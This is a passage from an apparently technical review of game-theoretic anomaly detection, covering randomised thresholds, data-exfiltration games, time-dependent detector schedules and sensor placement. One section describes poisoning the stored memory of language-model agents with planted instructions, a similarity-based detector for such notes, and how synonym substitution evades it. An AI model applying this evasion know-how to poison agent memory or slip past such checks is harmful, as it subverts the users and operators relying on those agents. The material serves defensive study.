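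A fixed threshold of 24 would also hold the attacker's payoff to 23, but it would flag 19% of benign users, compared with about 0.45% for the random threshold. The fixed threshold flags every user in a range where benign behaviour is still common, whereas the random threshold flags a user with 25 accesses only one time in 60.

This strategy also maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, so an attacker who plays differently can't reduce the defender's payoff below its equilibrium value. This guarantee depends on the payoffs being right. Dritsoula and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a detected attacker keeps the reward from a malicious phone app, which has already earned money by the time the app store removes it, but not from spam, since a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. They also assume that the penalty for being detected is the same for every attack, whereas a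 fine for tax fraud usually depends on the amount.

### When detection cancels the reward

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which an attacker gets nothing if their action raises an alarm. It also replaces the penalty for false alarms with a fixed false-alarm budget φ. The defender commits to a detector, and the attacker sees it and plays a best response.

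Let $c(f)$ be the inspection probability, the chance that an event with features $f$ raises an alarm and an analyst examines it. In the simplest version the defender sees the attacker's action exactly. The attacker's expected reward from action $f$ is then $(1-c(f))R(f)$. To hold the attacker to an expected reward of at most $V$, the defender needs

$$(1-c(f))\,R(f)\le V \quad\text{for every } f,$$

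and therefore

$$c(f)\ge 1-\frac{V}{R(f)} .$$

Inspecting anything more often than this would only add false alarms. A probability can't be negative, so the best detector for a given $V$ is

$$c(f)=\max\!\left(1-\frac{V}{R(f)},\,0\right).$$

The defender never inspects actions worth less than $V$. It inspects an action worth $2V$ with probability 50%, and one worth $10V$ with probability 90%.

It remains to find the smallest $V$ that the budget allows. A lower $V$ means more inspections and so more false alarms, so the defender can find it by repeated halving:

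1. Start with a range for $V$ from zero to the largest possible reward.
2. Take the midpoint, compute $c(f)$, and measure its average over benign events, which is the false-alarm rate.
3. If the rate exceeds φ, this $V$ is too ambitious, so continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
4. Stop when the range is small enough, and use its upper end.

The result is the least exploitable detector possible within the budget, if the defender knows the reward function and the benign distribution.

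### A worked example

Suppose the only feature is the volume of an upload, measured in multiples of the benign average. Benign volumes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a share $e^{-t}$ of benign uploads exceeds $t$. The attacker's reward equals the volume, and the false-alarm budget is 1%.

A fixed threshold must satisfy $e^{-t}=0.01$, which gives $t=\ln 100\approx4.61$. The attacker sends just under 4.61 every time.

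For the randomised detector, the false-alarm rate is

$$\int_V^\infty\left(1-\frac{V}{f}\right)e^{-f}\,df .$$

The search for $V$ can start with the interval from 0 to 4.61. The midpoint, 2.30, gives a rate of 2.5%, which is too high. The next midpoint, 3.45, gives 0.62%, so $V$ can be lower. The next, 2.88, gives 1.2%. Further halving gives $V\approx3.05$, about a third less than the fixed threshold allows.

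| Volume sent | Expected reward, fixed threshold | Inspection probability, randomised detector | Expected reward, randomised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3.05 | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 34% | 3.05 |
| 6.1 | 0 | 50% | 3.05 |
| 30.5 | 0 | 90% | 3.05 |

A defender using a fixed threshold would have to flag 4.7% of benign uploads, nearly five times the budget, to limit the attacker to 3.05.

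The defender can implement the detector by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each upload and raising an alarm if $c(f)\ge u$. This is equivalent to using a random volume threshold of $V/(1-u)$, which is higher than the fixed threshold about two thirds of the time. The randomised detector therefore misses some large uploads, but it also raises fewer false alarms on them, so it can occasionally inspect uploads between 3.05 and 4.61 without raising more false alarms overall.

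The advantage shrinks as the budget gets tighter. With a budget of 0.005%, the attacker gains 9.90 against the fixed threshold and 7.65 against the randomised detector, a reduction of 23% instead of 34%.

### Attacks mixed with benign traffic

The formula requires the defender to see the attacker's action on its own, but often the defender sees only a total. Petrova and colleagues give the example of a thief who uploads files through a Dropbox folder on an infected computer, while the detector checks the hourly total, which also includes the owner's uploads. A given total could be a large theft in a quiet hour or a small one in a busy hour, so the defender can't infer the attacker's reward from it.

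One solution is to divide the feature space into a grid and compute an inspection probability for each cell with linear programming. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so Petrova and colleagues could use 1,000 steps with one feature but only four steps per feature with five. With ten features, the program didn't finish within 24 hours.

Their alternative trains a neural network that takes the observed features and outputs an inspection probability. Each round of training has three steps:

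1. Search for the attacker's best response to the current network, by sampling random actions and improving each one step by step.
2. Adjust the network so that it is more likely to inspect what the defender would see after that action, including the benign traffic mixed in.
3. Compare the false-alarm rate with the budget, and raise the penalty on false alarms if the rate is too high or lower it if there is room.

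The second step minimises

$$-\,\mathbb E[\log c(f)] + \lambda\,(F-\varphi),$$

where the average runs over the observations $f$ that the attacker's action could produce, $F$ is the current false-alarm rate and λ is the penalty. During training, the network swings between too many false alarms and too much exploitability. Petrova and colleagues therefore keep all the intermediate networks and choose the best pair to use at random. The pair's false-alarm rate is the weighted average of the two rates. Its exploitability is at most the weighted average of the two exploitabilities, because the attacker doesn't know which network will judge the next event.

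The network could be compared with the closed-form detector on artificial data where the attacker's action was visible. With 20 features, the network's exploitability was 6.5% higher on average. The grid was already more than 15% worse with five features. Training the network took nearly an hour with one feature and over 14 hours with 20, mostly because of the search for best responses. Training also doesn't strictly enforce the false-alarm budget on new data. With a 5% budget and three features, the average false-alarm rate on test data was 5.5%.

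### The test on DNS queries

Petrova and colleagues also tested the method on 20,000 real queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An attacker can smuggle data out by encoding it in the names that an infected computer looks up. Few networks can block these queries, because ordinary browsing depends on them.

The researchers grouped queries to the same domain within 20 seconds and described each group by three features: the total length of the queries, their total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special characters. They approximated the attacker's reward by multiplying length by entropy. Each detector was limited to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

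| Detector | Exploitability | Reward from the attacker's best action if undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Game-trained network | 58.75 | 146.69 |
| PCA | 85.83 | 167.17 |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 |

The attacker gained 46% more against PCA, the least exploitable of the four standard detectors, than against the game-trained network, and more than twice as much against the most exploitable. The last column gives the reward the attacker was aiming for. The attacker's best action got past the game-trained network about 40% of the time, calculated by dividing the attacker's gain by that reward.

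These exploitabilities are estimates because Petrova and colleagues couldn't compute the best response exactly. They sampled 30,000 random actions and took the best. When they repeated this 10,000 times for their own detector, the result stayed between 58.37 and 58.75, so sampling noise was small. But a better attack could lie in a small region that random sampling rarely reaches, so the true exploitability may be higher.

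The comparison also does not show whether the game-trained network did better because its training used the attacker's reward or because it could randomise, since the standard detectors had neither advantage. Testing PCA with a random threshold would have helped to separate the two effects. The 5% budget is a thousand times the one used in earlier sections, and the worked example suggests that randomising helps less when the budget is as small as the earlier 0.005%.

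*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) compared fixed and random strategies more directly, testing seven strategies for a defender with a limited budget. At every budget, a randomised best response to the attacker beat all the others, including the deterministic best response, which the attacker could exploit more easily.

### When the defender doesn't know the reward

Misjudging the attacker's reward can undo the benefit of randomising. In the worked example, suppose the reward is the square of the volume, perhaps because a complete database is worth much more than its parts. An upload of 30.5 still has a 10% chance of getting through, so its expected reward is now 93. The most the attacker could gain under the fixed threshold is about 21. A thief who needs the whole file of 30.5 has a 10% chance of getting it past the randomised detector and no chance with the fixed threshold.

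The defender can reduce this risk by always inspecting very large uploads. In the example, inspecting every upload above a volume of 10 would raise the false-alarm rate by only about 0.001 percentage points, because benign uploads that large are rare. The increase would be larger with heavier-tailed traffic.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, build uncertainty about the reward into the game. The defender doesn't know which type of attacker will appear but has a probability for each type. A type-$i$ attacker gains $w_i(v)$ if undetected and loses $\ell_i(v)$ if detected. The defender chooses a limit $G_i$ on the expected gain of each type, and the inspection probability is

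$$\pi(v)=\max\!\left(0,\;\max_i\frac{w_i(v)-G_i}{w_i(v)+\ell_i(v)}\right).$$

If detection only cancels the reward, $\ell_i(v)$ is zero and the fraction becomes $1-G_i/w_i(v)$, the formula of Petrova and colleagues. With several types, the defender uses the highest probability that any type requires. Suppose an upload is worth 4 to one type, with a limit of 3, and 8 to another, with a limit of 5. Keeping the first type within its limit requires a 25% chance of inspection, and the second requires 37.5%, so the defender inspects 37.5% of such uploads. Adding a type can therefore cause more false alarms.

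The defender only has to find one number for each type, however many features there are. Roussillon and Loiseau estimate these numbers from labelled data without first modelling benign behaviour. As the sample grows, the chance of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially, though the theorem doesn't give the rate.

They illustrate the method with 284,807 card payments from September 2013, replacing the recorded frauds with a simulated attacker who gains the amount of the payment if undetected. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fixed share of its amount. The detector flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time when that share is 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it is 7.4%. By the formula, the bank loses on average roughly €70 per fraud in the first case and €630 in the second.

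A defender without past data can adjust the limits after every event, lowering the limit for a type whenever an attacker of that type appears. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender's total extra loss over the best fixed strategy then grows only with the square root of the number of events. But the proof assumes that the defender learns after each event whether it was an attack and, if so, the attacker's type, which may not hold in intrusion detection, where a missed attack may stay unknown for months.

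### Attackers who try again

An attacker who can send test events and see which ones raise an alarm can narrow the range containing a fixed threshold about a thousandfold with ten tests. Detectors with many features are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, presents efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), later work extended near-optimal evasion to a broader class of classifiers, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

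An attacker can learn a randomised detector's inspection probabilities by testing it, but the guarantee already assumes that the attacker knows them. However, the attacker must not learn the current draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the attacker sees the draw before acting, the defender's expected payoff is an average over fixed configurations, so it can't exceed the payoff of the best one.

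Randomising can even be worse than using a fixed threshold if the attacker learns which threshold was drawn. Suppose the defender in the worked example draws one threshold each morning and the attacker finds it with a few harmless uploads. The attacker can then send just under that day's threshold. Even if the defender always inspects uploads above 10, the attacker gets 6.7 on average, compared with 4.61 against the fixed threshold.

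Drawing a new threshold for every event prevents this but lets the attacker succeed by retrying. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show that if a classifier resists an attack with probability $p$, it resists $N$ independent attempts with probability only $p^N$. An upload of 30.5 has a 10% chance of passing on a single attempt, but an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in, and advise designers to avoid randomness where possible.

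The experiments used image classifiers that add random noise to their input. One such defence was always less robust to repeated attempts than a version that reused the same noise. But randomness could help against a single carefully optimised attack. For another defence, accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns.

The two lines of research make different assumptions about the attacker, so they disagree less than they seem to. A thief who wants as much data as possible gains at most 3.05 per attempt against the randomised detector and 4.61 against the fixed one, however often the thief tries. The Nag Factor matters for an attacker who needs only one success, such as a single exploit that takes over a server, and who loses little by failing. If the attacker loses a stolen account or an infected machine with each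 alarm, the upload of 30.5 succeeds only after nine such losses on average.

Caulfield (2025), in *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game*, studies an attack that continues until an alarm stops it. The thief divides an amount of data $D$ into $n$ equal parts and sends one per round, on top of normal traffic that varies at random. If each round stays undetected with probability $q$, the expected haul is

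$$\frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q^i .$$

Sending data out faster gains the thief more per round but raises the chance of an alarm. At equilibrium both sides randomise, the defender over thresholds and the thief over routes through the network. In the main example, the thief expects to steal about 1.1 of 20 units. When Caulfield increased the amount of data available, the amount the thief expected to steal hardly changed. The thief kept roughly the same rate and planned for 280 to 350 rounds instead of 40 to 50, because alarms depend on the rate, not the total. The model assumes that any alarm on the thief's route ends the attack. If analysts sometimes dismiss a real alarm as false, the thief has more time and can take more.

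## Choosing thresholds over time and across many sensors

Contaminating a city's water does more harm at breakfast time than at three in the morning, and some machines in a network matter more than others. The games in the previous section leave out these differences. A defender can accept more false alarms at the times and places where a missed attack would do more harm, and fewer at others. An attacker will look for the times and places where the detector is least sensitive.

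### Damage that depends on timing

In *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) divide a day into $T$ time steps. The defender commits to a threshold $\eta_k$ for each step $k$. The attacker knows all the thresholds and chooses a starting time $k_a$ and a type of attack $a$, such as introducing a particular contaminant. The attack continues until the detector raises an alarm.

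The detector uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. If $r(k)$ is the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value, the test keeps a running total

$$S(k)=\max\big(0,\;S(k-1)+r(k)-b\big)$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds $\eta_k$. The small constant $b$ pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. A low threshold catches attacks early but causes more false alarms. Evidence keeps building up while the threshold is high, so lowering it can immediately expose an attack that has been running for hours.

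Let $\delta(\eta,a)$ be the number of steps after which threshold $\eta$ catches an attack of type $a$. The detector then catches the attack at the first step σ for which $\delta(\eta_\sigma,a)\le\sigma-k_a$. The defender's loss is

$$L = C_d N + C_f\sum_{k=1}^{T} FP(\eta_k) + \sum_{k=k_a}^{\sigma} D(k,a).$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the threshold changes, $C_d$ is the cost of each change, $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm, $FP(\eta)$ is the probability of a false alarm in one step, and $D(k,a)$ is the damage the attack does in step $k$. The attacker maximises the last sum, so the best schedule is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

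Suppose the defender plans for six hours. An attack causes 10 units of loss per hour in hours 3 and 4, when demand peaks, and 1 unit per hour otherwise. A low threshold catches an attack in the hour it starts, but its false alarms cause 3 units of loss per hour. A high threshold's false alarms cause only 1 unit per hour, but it doesn't catch an attack until the attack's third hour. Each change of threshold adds 1 unit of loss.

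| Hours with the low threshold | False alarms | Changes | Worst damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 21 | 27 |
| All | 18 | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 and 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 only | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 |

Making the detector sensitive only in hour 3 is as safe as keeping it sensitive throughout the peak, and it causes fewer false alarms. In that hour it catches every attack already under way, and an attacker who waits until hour 4 has only one busy hour left.

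### Computing the schedule

The example has only 64 possible schedules, but ten thresholds and 144 ten-minute steps give $10^{144}$. Ghafouri and colleagues avoid trying them all by using dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backwards, reusing each result. The inputs are the damage function, the delay and false-alarm probability of each threshold, and the two costs. The algorithm has three steps:

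1. Set a limit $P$ on the damage that any attack may do.
2. Working backwards from the last time step, find the cheapest thresholds that keep every attack within $P$.
3. Repeat this for every amount of damage that some attack could do, and choose the $P$ for which the cost plus $P$ is smallest.

The second step rests on the fact that most of the past doesn't matter. At step $n$, the defender needs to know only the previous threshold $\eta'$ and the number of steps $m$ for which the oldest undetected attack could have been running. With one type of attack, the lowest cost from step $n$ onwards is infinite if

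$$\sum_{k=n-m}^{n}D(k)>P,$$

because an attack could already have exceeded the limit. Otherwise it is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(n,m,\eta')=\min_{\eta}\Big[C_f\,FP(\eta)+C_d\,\mathbf 1[\eta\ne\eta']+\mathrm{Cost}\big(n+1,\;\min\{\delta(\eta),m+1\},\;\eta\big)\Big],$$

with no charge for a change at the first step.

Suppose $P=12$ in the example. By hour 3, an attack could have been running since hour 1 and done 12 units of damage, which is just acceptable. If the defender keeps the high threshold in hour 3, an attack that began in hour 2 will still be running in hour 4 and will have done 21 units, so that choice has infinite cost. The low threshold resets $m$ to zero, after which the defender can safely use the high threshold for the rest of the period.

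With several types of attack, the algorithm has to keep a separate $m$ for each. If there are $A$ types, $d$ possible delays and $h$ thresholds, the running time is of order

$$T^2\,d^{A+2}A^2h .$$

This running time grows only polynomially with the length of the schedule, but each additional type of attack multiplies it by more than $d$. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) gives an earlier version whose worst-case running time for a single type of attack is of order $T^6$. Both versions run much faster in practice if they compute only the costs that the recursion needs.

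### The water-network test

Ghafouri and colleagues based their case study on water-quality measurements that an American utility had taken every ten minutes for six weeks. They simulated contamination attacks of six strengths by exaggerating the readings' deviations from their averages. Damage grew with the strength of the attack and the demand for water at that time of day. They set the loss from a false alarm at 10 and the loss from a change of threshold at 1.

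| | Best fixed threshold | Time-dependent thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss | 222.45 | 187.72 |
| Damage from the attacker's best response | 144 | 120 |
| Expected false alarms per day | 7.8 | 5.9 |

The last row is the loss minus the damage and the cost of nine threshold changes. The schedule reduced the total loss by 16%, with less damage and fewer false alarms. Over 42 simulated days, the average loss was 195.83, about 4% more than the algorithm had predicted. The schedule's advantage shrank as the cost of each threshold change rose, and disappeared when that cost reached 13.5.

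In the 2016 paper's smaller example, with 24 hourly steps, the schedule reduced the loss by 24%. It did so by making the detector almost insensitive for the first 11 hours, when little water was in use.

Both examples use illustrative costs, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real utility would save. The false-alarm rates are also high. In the case study, 5.9 false alarms in 144 steps is a rate of about 4%. That may be tolerable for one detector that makes a decision every ten minutes, but not for one that judges a million events a day.

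Burst pipes contaminate water too, and they happen at random times. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also computed thresholds for an even mix of attacks and random faults. These thresholds did much worse against attacks alone than thresholds designed for attacks. The thresholds designed for attacks did almost as well on the mix as those computed for it, because they are insensitive only when a fault does little harm.

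### Thresholds on interdependent computers

An attacker may also combine targets. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, study a set of computers that each have their own detector. The attacker chooses a set $A$ of computers, and the attack fails if any of their detectors raises an alarm. If detector $s$ misses an attack with probability $f_s$, independently of the others, the expected damage is

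$$D(A)\prod_{s\in A} f_s .$$

The defender sets every $f_s$, and false alarms on every computer add to the defender's loss. Attacking more computers increases the damage but also the risk of detection. Suppose an attacker can do 10 units of damage with one compromised computer and 15 with two. If each detector independently misses 80% of attacks, the expected damage is 8 from attacking one computer and $15\times0.64=9.6$ from attacking both. If each misses 60%, the expected damage is 6 from one and 5.4 from both, so the attacker does better by attacking only one.

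When the defender sets the thresholds optimally, every computer is a target in at least one of the attacker's best attacks. If some computer were not, the defender could raise that computer's threshold slightly and get fewer false alarms without making it attractive enough to attack.

Laszka and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best set of computers is NP-hard. They show that solving this problem would also solve a known hard problem, finding $k$ points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. They give every detector a miss probability of $e^{-1/k}$ and define damage so that a computer directly connected to an earlier member of the set adds nothing. The attacker can then reach an expected damage of $k/e$ only by finding $k$ computers, no two of which are directly connected.

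This is a problem for the defender, who has to know the best attack to evaluate any choice of thresholds. Laszka and colleagues approximate the best attack with a greedy search that repeatedly adds the computer that increases the expected damage most. In random tests with two to ten sensors, the greedy attack was optimal at least 94.9% of the time and always achieved at least 75% of the best attack's damage.

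The greedy search can still fail badly. For example, an attacker might face 100 unprotected computers worth 1 each and one computer worth 101 whose detector misses 1% of attacks. The greedy search starts with the valuable computer, because 1.01 is more than 1, and ends up attacking every computer, for an expected damage of 2.01. Attacking only the unprotected computers would yield 100. A defender who checks thresholds only against the greedy attack may therefore think the system is much safer than it is.

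The defender searches for thresholds using simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps those that help, and occasionally accepts a harmful one to avoid stopping at a local optimum. In an example with three computers, the best uniform threshold had a loss at least 8% higher than the thresholds this search found. In a model water network with 168 pipes and 18 sensors, the loss was at least 18% higher, though there the researchers used the greedy attack.

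*Detection and mitigation of attacks on transportation networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) adds a third stage to this kind of game. After detecting an attack on traffic lights, the operator changes the timing of the lights it still controls to reduce congestion. The damage then depends on both how soon the operator detects the attack and how well it can respond.

### False sensor data below the alarm level

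The schedules above assume that evidence of an attack builds up until the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who controls the sensor readings can prevent this.

A typical control system predicts each reading from a model of the plant and compares the prediction with the reading it receives. The normalised difference is the residual, and the anomaly score can be its squared length. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who knows the model and can read and replace every measurement. The attacker can choose the residual by computing the controller's prediction, adding a small deviation and sending the result in place of the true reading. The attacker can then push the plant away from its proper state without raising an alarm by keeping the score just under the threshold at every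 step.

Against this attacker, the threshold limits the damage instead of leading to detection. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Choosing a Detector Tuning* (2018), Umsonst and Sandberg model the choice of a single threshold as a Stackelberg game in which the defender minimises the cost of false alarms plus the impact of the attack. They prove that a best threshold always exists under some practical assumptions, and give two conditions, either of which guarantees that there is only one.

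### Switching thresholds at random

Umsonst and colleagues replace the single threshold with a random choice, which they call a moving target defence. At the start of each period, the defender draws a threshold from a fixed list. Each threshold corresponds to an average time τ between false alarms, and the list runs from the lowest, $\tau_1$, to the highest, $\tau_m$. An attack gains nothing if the detector catches it. Because the switching happens in the detector, it doesn't disturb the control of the plant, unlike defences that add random signals to the system.

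The defender may be unsure what the attacker wants to damage, and gives each type of attacker $j$ a probability $\pi_j$. Let $I_m^{\,j}$ be the most damage type $j$ can do without exceeding the highest threshold, and let $c_F/\tau$ be the cost of false alarms. An equilibrium with random switching exists exactly when

$$\frac{c_F}{\tau_{m-1}}-\frac{c_F}{\tau_m}\;\le\;\sum_j \pi_j\,I_m^{\,j} .$$

The left side is the extra false-alarm cost of using the second-highest threshold instead of the highest. If this cost exceeds the expected damage from the worst attacks, the defender should always use the highest threshold. When switching is worthwhile, a linear program finds the probabilities.

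With only one type of attacker, the solution is the inspection rule of Petrova and colleagues from the previous section, applied to a whole period instead of a single event. Let $I_j$ be the greatest damage that stays below threshold $j$, and let $i$ be the lowest threshold in use. An attack with damage $I_j$ then escapes detection with probability $I_i/I_j$, so its expected damage is $I_i$.

Umsonst and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process with four connected water tanks. The defender could choose from six thresholds, with average times between false alarms of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 samples. Against a known type of attacker, the defender never used the first threshold and used the others with probabilities of about 33%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 33%. The published probabilities are enough to compare this strategy with fixed thresholds.

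| Threshold (samples between false alarms) | False-alarm cost | Worst expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 432 | 534 | 966 |
| Always 1,000 | 43 | 801 | 844 |
| Always 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,601 | 1,601 |
| Random switching | 152 | 534 | 685 |

Random switching costs 19% less than the best fixed threshold. It limits damage as much as a permanent threshold of 100 would, with about a third of the false alarms. But at two samples a second, it still raises a false alarm every 2.4 minutes on average, compared with every 8.3 minutes for the best fixed threshold. No control room could investigate that many. A higher cost per false alarm would move the equilibrium towards higher thresholds.

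In another scenario, the defender thought there was a 60% chance of no attacker, and that an attacker, if present, was equally likely to target any of the four tanks. The defender then used no threshold below 1,000 and chose the highest threshold half the time.

The model also assumes that the attack ends before the next switch and that detection cancels all the damage. Umsonst and colleagues call the second assumption strong and say it mostly benefits the defender. It is reasonable if the operator can shut a valve at once, but less so if the harm is done before the alarm sounds.

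### Sensors along an attacker's route

An intruder often has to pass several sensors on the way to a target. If each of 100 sensors has a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 0.5%, so defenders have to divide the total false-alarm rate they can accept among the sensors.

Lin and colleagues include this in a game about where to place sensors in a network. Within limits on cost, server capacity and total false alarms, the defender decides which links to monitor, which kind of sensor to use, and whether to process the data locally or on a shared server. The attacker chooses routes to one or more targets.

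An attacker who can see the sensors can easily find the best route. The chance of passing undetected is the product of the chances on each link, so the attacker can give each link a length of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is its detection probability, and run a standard shortest-path algorithm. Choosing where to put the sensors is much harder. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best placement is NP-hard even when there is one kind of sensor, it is perfect, and the only limit is on the number of sensors.

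If the defender chooses the sensor placement at random and hides the result, the attacker's problem becomes NP-hard as well. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch. Perfect sensors cover both left branches half the time and both right branches the other half, so each branch is open half the time. An attacker who stays on one side gets through 50% of the time, but one who switches sides is always caught. No fixed set of link lengths can represent these probabilities, so the shortest-path method fails.

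Lin and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. On networks small enough to check exhaustively, their method for visible placements came within 3.64% of the best result on average. For hidden random placements, the defender's payoff differed from the exact solution by 0.433% to 0.466% on average. The methods also run on larger networks, where there is no exact solution to compare them against.

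The attacker in Lin and colleagues' model chooses a complete route in advance, but a skilled intruder can change plans along the way. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, model such an intruder with a Markov decision process, in which the attacker chooses the next step at each compromised machine. The defender visits the network at random times to place detectors and doesn't know where the attacker is, so the defender plans for an attacker at every possible starting point.

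The attacker's chance of success depends strongly on how often the defender visits. Suppose the attacker's steps and the defender's visits both happen at random, at average rates $s$ and $v$. If no detector stops the attack, the attacker completes $n$ steps before the next visit with probability $\big(s/(s+v)\big)^n$. An attacker who is five steps from the target and averages three steps between visits succeeds 24% of the time. Doubling the frequency of visits reduces this to 8%.

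Kouam and Rass compare attackers who know the placement exactly, those who have only probabilistic beliefs about it, and those who know nothing about it. They tested their methods on attack graphs, which map how one compromise leads to another, for a computer network and two industrial robots. Optimised placements did significantly better than simple rules, and the defender benefited from limiting what the attacker could learn. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because they regard random ones as difficult to carry out in practice. Fixed placements give up some of the secrecy that makes random placement useful.

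### Poisoned memory in language-model agents

Some AI agents built on language models store notes from past sessions and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new request. An attacker can plant a note containing harmful instructions, which may then affect many later sessions. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes this as a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a threshold for accepting new notes and the attacker designs notes to get past it.

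The agent represents each note and each request as a vector, and retrieves the notes with the highest cosine similarity to the request, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A poisoned note has to be similar to the requests it targets. MEMSAD uses this as its warning sign. In its basic form, the anomaly score of a new note is its highest similarity to any recent request, and the detector rejects the note if

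$$s>\hat\mu+\kappa\hat\sigma ,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of benign notes and κ sets the strictness. Most anomaly detectors look for observations too far from normal data, but this one looks for notes suspiciously close to what users ask.

Gowda proves that the score and the similarity used for retrieval have the same gradient. Any small continuous change to a note's vector that lowers its score therefore also makes the agent less likely to retrieve it. Gowda also proves that detection is guaranteed if the note's similarity to the targeted request exceeds that of every benign reference note by more than $\kappa\hat\sigma$ plus the calibration error. The guarantee requires the targeted request to be typical of recent ones, so a malicious user who manipulates the request history can invalidate it.

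A poisoned note can score above ordinary notes but below the level at which detection is guaranteed. Suppose benign scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and κ is 2, so the threshold is 0.50. If the best benign note for a request has a similarity of 0.46, a poisoned note at 0.48 is retrieved first and passes the detector. The guarantee doesn't apply until the poisoned note reaches at least 0.56. The proofs show that an attacker must give up some similarity to evade detection, but the poisoned note may still be similar enough to be retrieved first.

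The version Gowda deploys averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent requests, to catch notes aimed at many requests at once. This weakens the first result, because the two gradients are no longer identical and stay aligned only under an extra assumption.

In experiments on complete attacks, combinations of defences caught every poisoned note in three kinds of attack and raised no false alarms. However, even zero false alarms among 1,000 benign notes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, well above a budget of 0.005%. The experiments also showed that attackers, who write words and can't move a vector continuously, could evade detection by replacing words with synonyms, with almost no loss of retrieval success. An extended version that also compares short sequences of characters only partly prevents this.

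### Attackers who make mistakes

Most of these games assume that the attacker always finds the best response. Quantal response is a common model of less reliable attackers. If target $j$ has expected utility $U_j$ for the attacker, the attacker chooses it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}} .$$

When λ is zero, the choice is completely random, and as λ grows, it approaches the best response. If λ is 1 and two targets are worth 5 and 4, the attacker chooses the better one 73% of the time.

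*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to decoys, fake machines that a defender plants to trap intruders. It compared a strategy designed for quantal attackers with the standard Stackelberg strategy on two simulated networks with real software vulnerabilities. The quantal strategy gave the defender a higher payoff in all 144 scenarios in which the defender misjudged the attacker and in 25 variations of the game. The gains ranged from 46% to 175%, but these percentages depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

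Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal strategy to do better by spreading decoys over more targets, but for moderately rational attackers the two strategies were nearly identical. The difference came from ties, where an attacker is indifferent between several targets. The standard theory assumes that the attacker then chooses the target that is best for the defender, but a slightly random attacker spreads attacks evenly over the tied targets. Ties arise in real networks because many machines are interchangeable, such as three copies of the same vulnerable server. In one network, the standard strategy left five targets tied, and the theory overstated the defender's payoff by about half a point. In the other, it left nine tied, and the theory overstated the payoff by about 17 points.

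These results concern decoys and don't carry over directly to thresholds. Random switching is designed to make the attacker indifferent between attacks, so ties are common. But in the games of Ghafouri, Laszka and Umsonst, the attacker maximises the same damage that the defender wants to limit, so tied attacks are equally harmful, and an attacker who makes mistakes can't do more damage than one who responds perfectly. Ties matter in the model of Lin and colleagues, where the two sides may value a target differently. They analyse both the most and the least favourable ways of breaking ties.

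Quantal response also needs an estimate of λ. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a method called MATCH can do better when that estimate is poor. MATCH limits the harm from any deviation without modelling its cause.

For a threshold schedule, misjudging the damage is more dangerous than misjudging the attacker's rationality. In the six-hour example, suppose the schedule assumes that an attack does 1 unit of damage during hour 1, but it actually does 15, perhaps because a hospital fills its tanks then. An attack that starts in hour 1 then does 26 units of damage before the detector catches it in hour 3. The schedule's total loss rises from 22 to 36, which is worse than the 32 for a permanently high threshold or the 33 for a permanently low one.

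## Heuristic hardening and how it compares

Computing an equilibrium detector requires a list of the attacker's options and a value for each, while robust estimators require a description of benign data. Both are hard to write down for photographs, program files or the readings of a whole factory, so defenders in these settings rely mostly on heuristics. Heuristics need neither, but they give no bound on what an untried attack can do.

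### What the main heuristics assume

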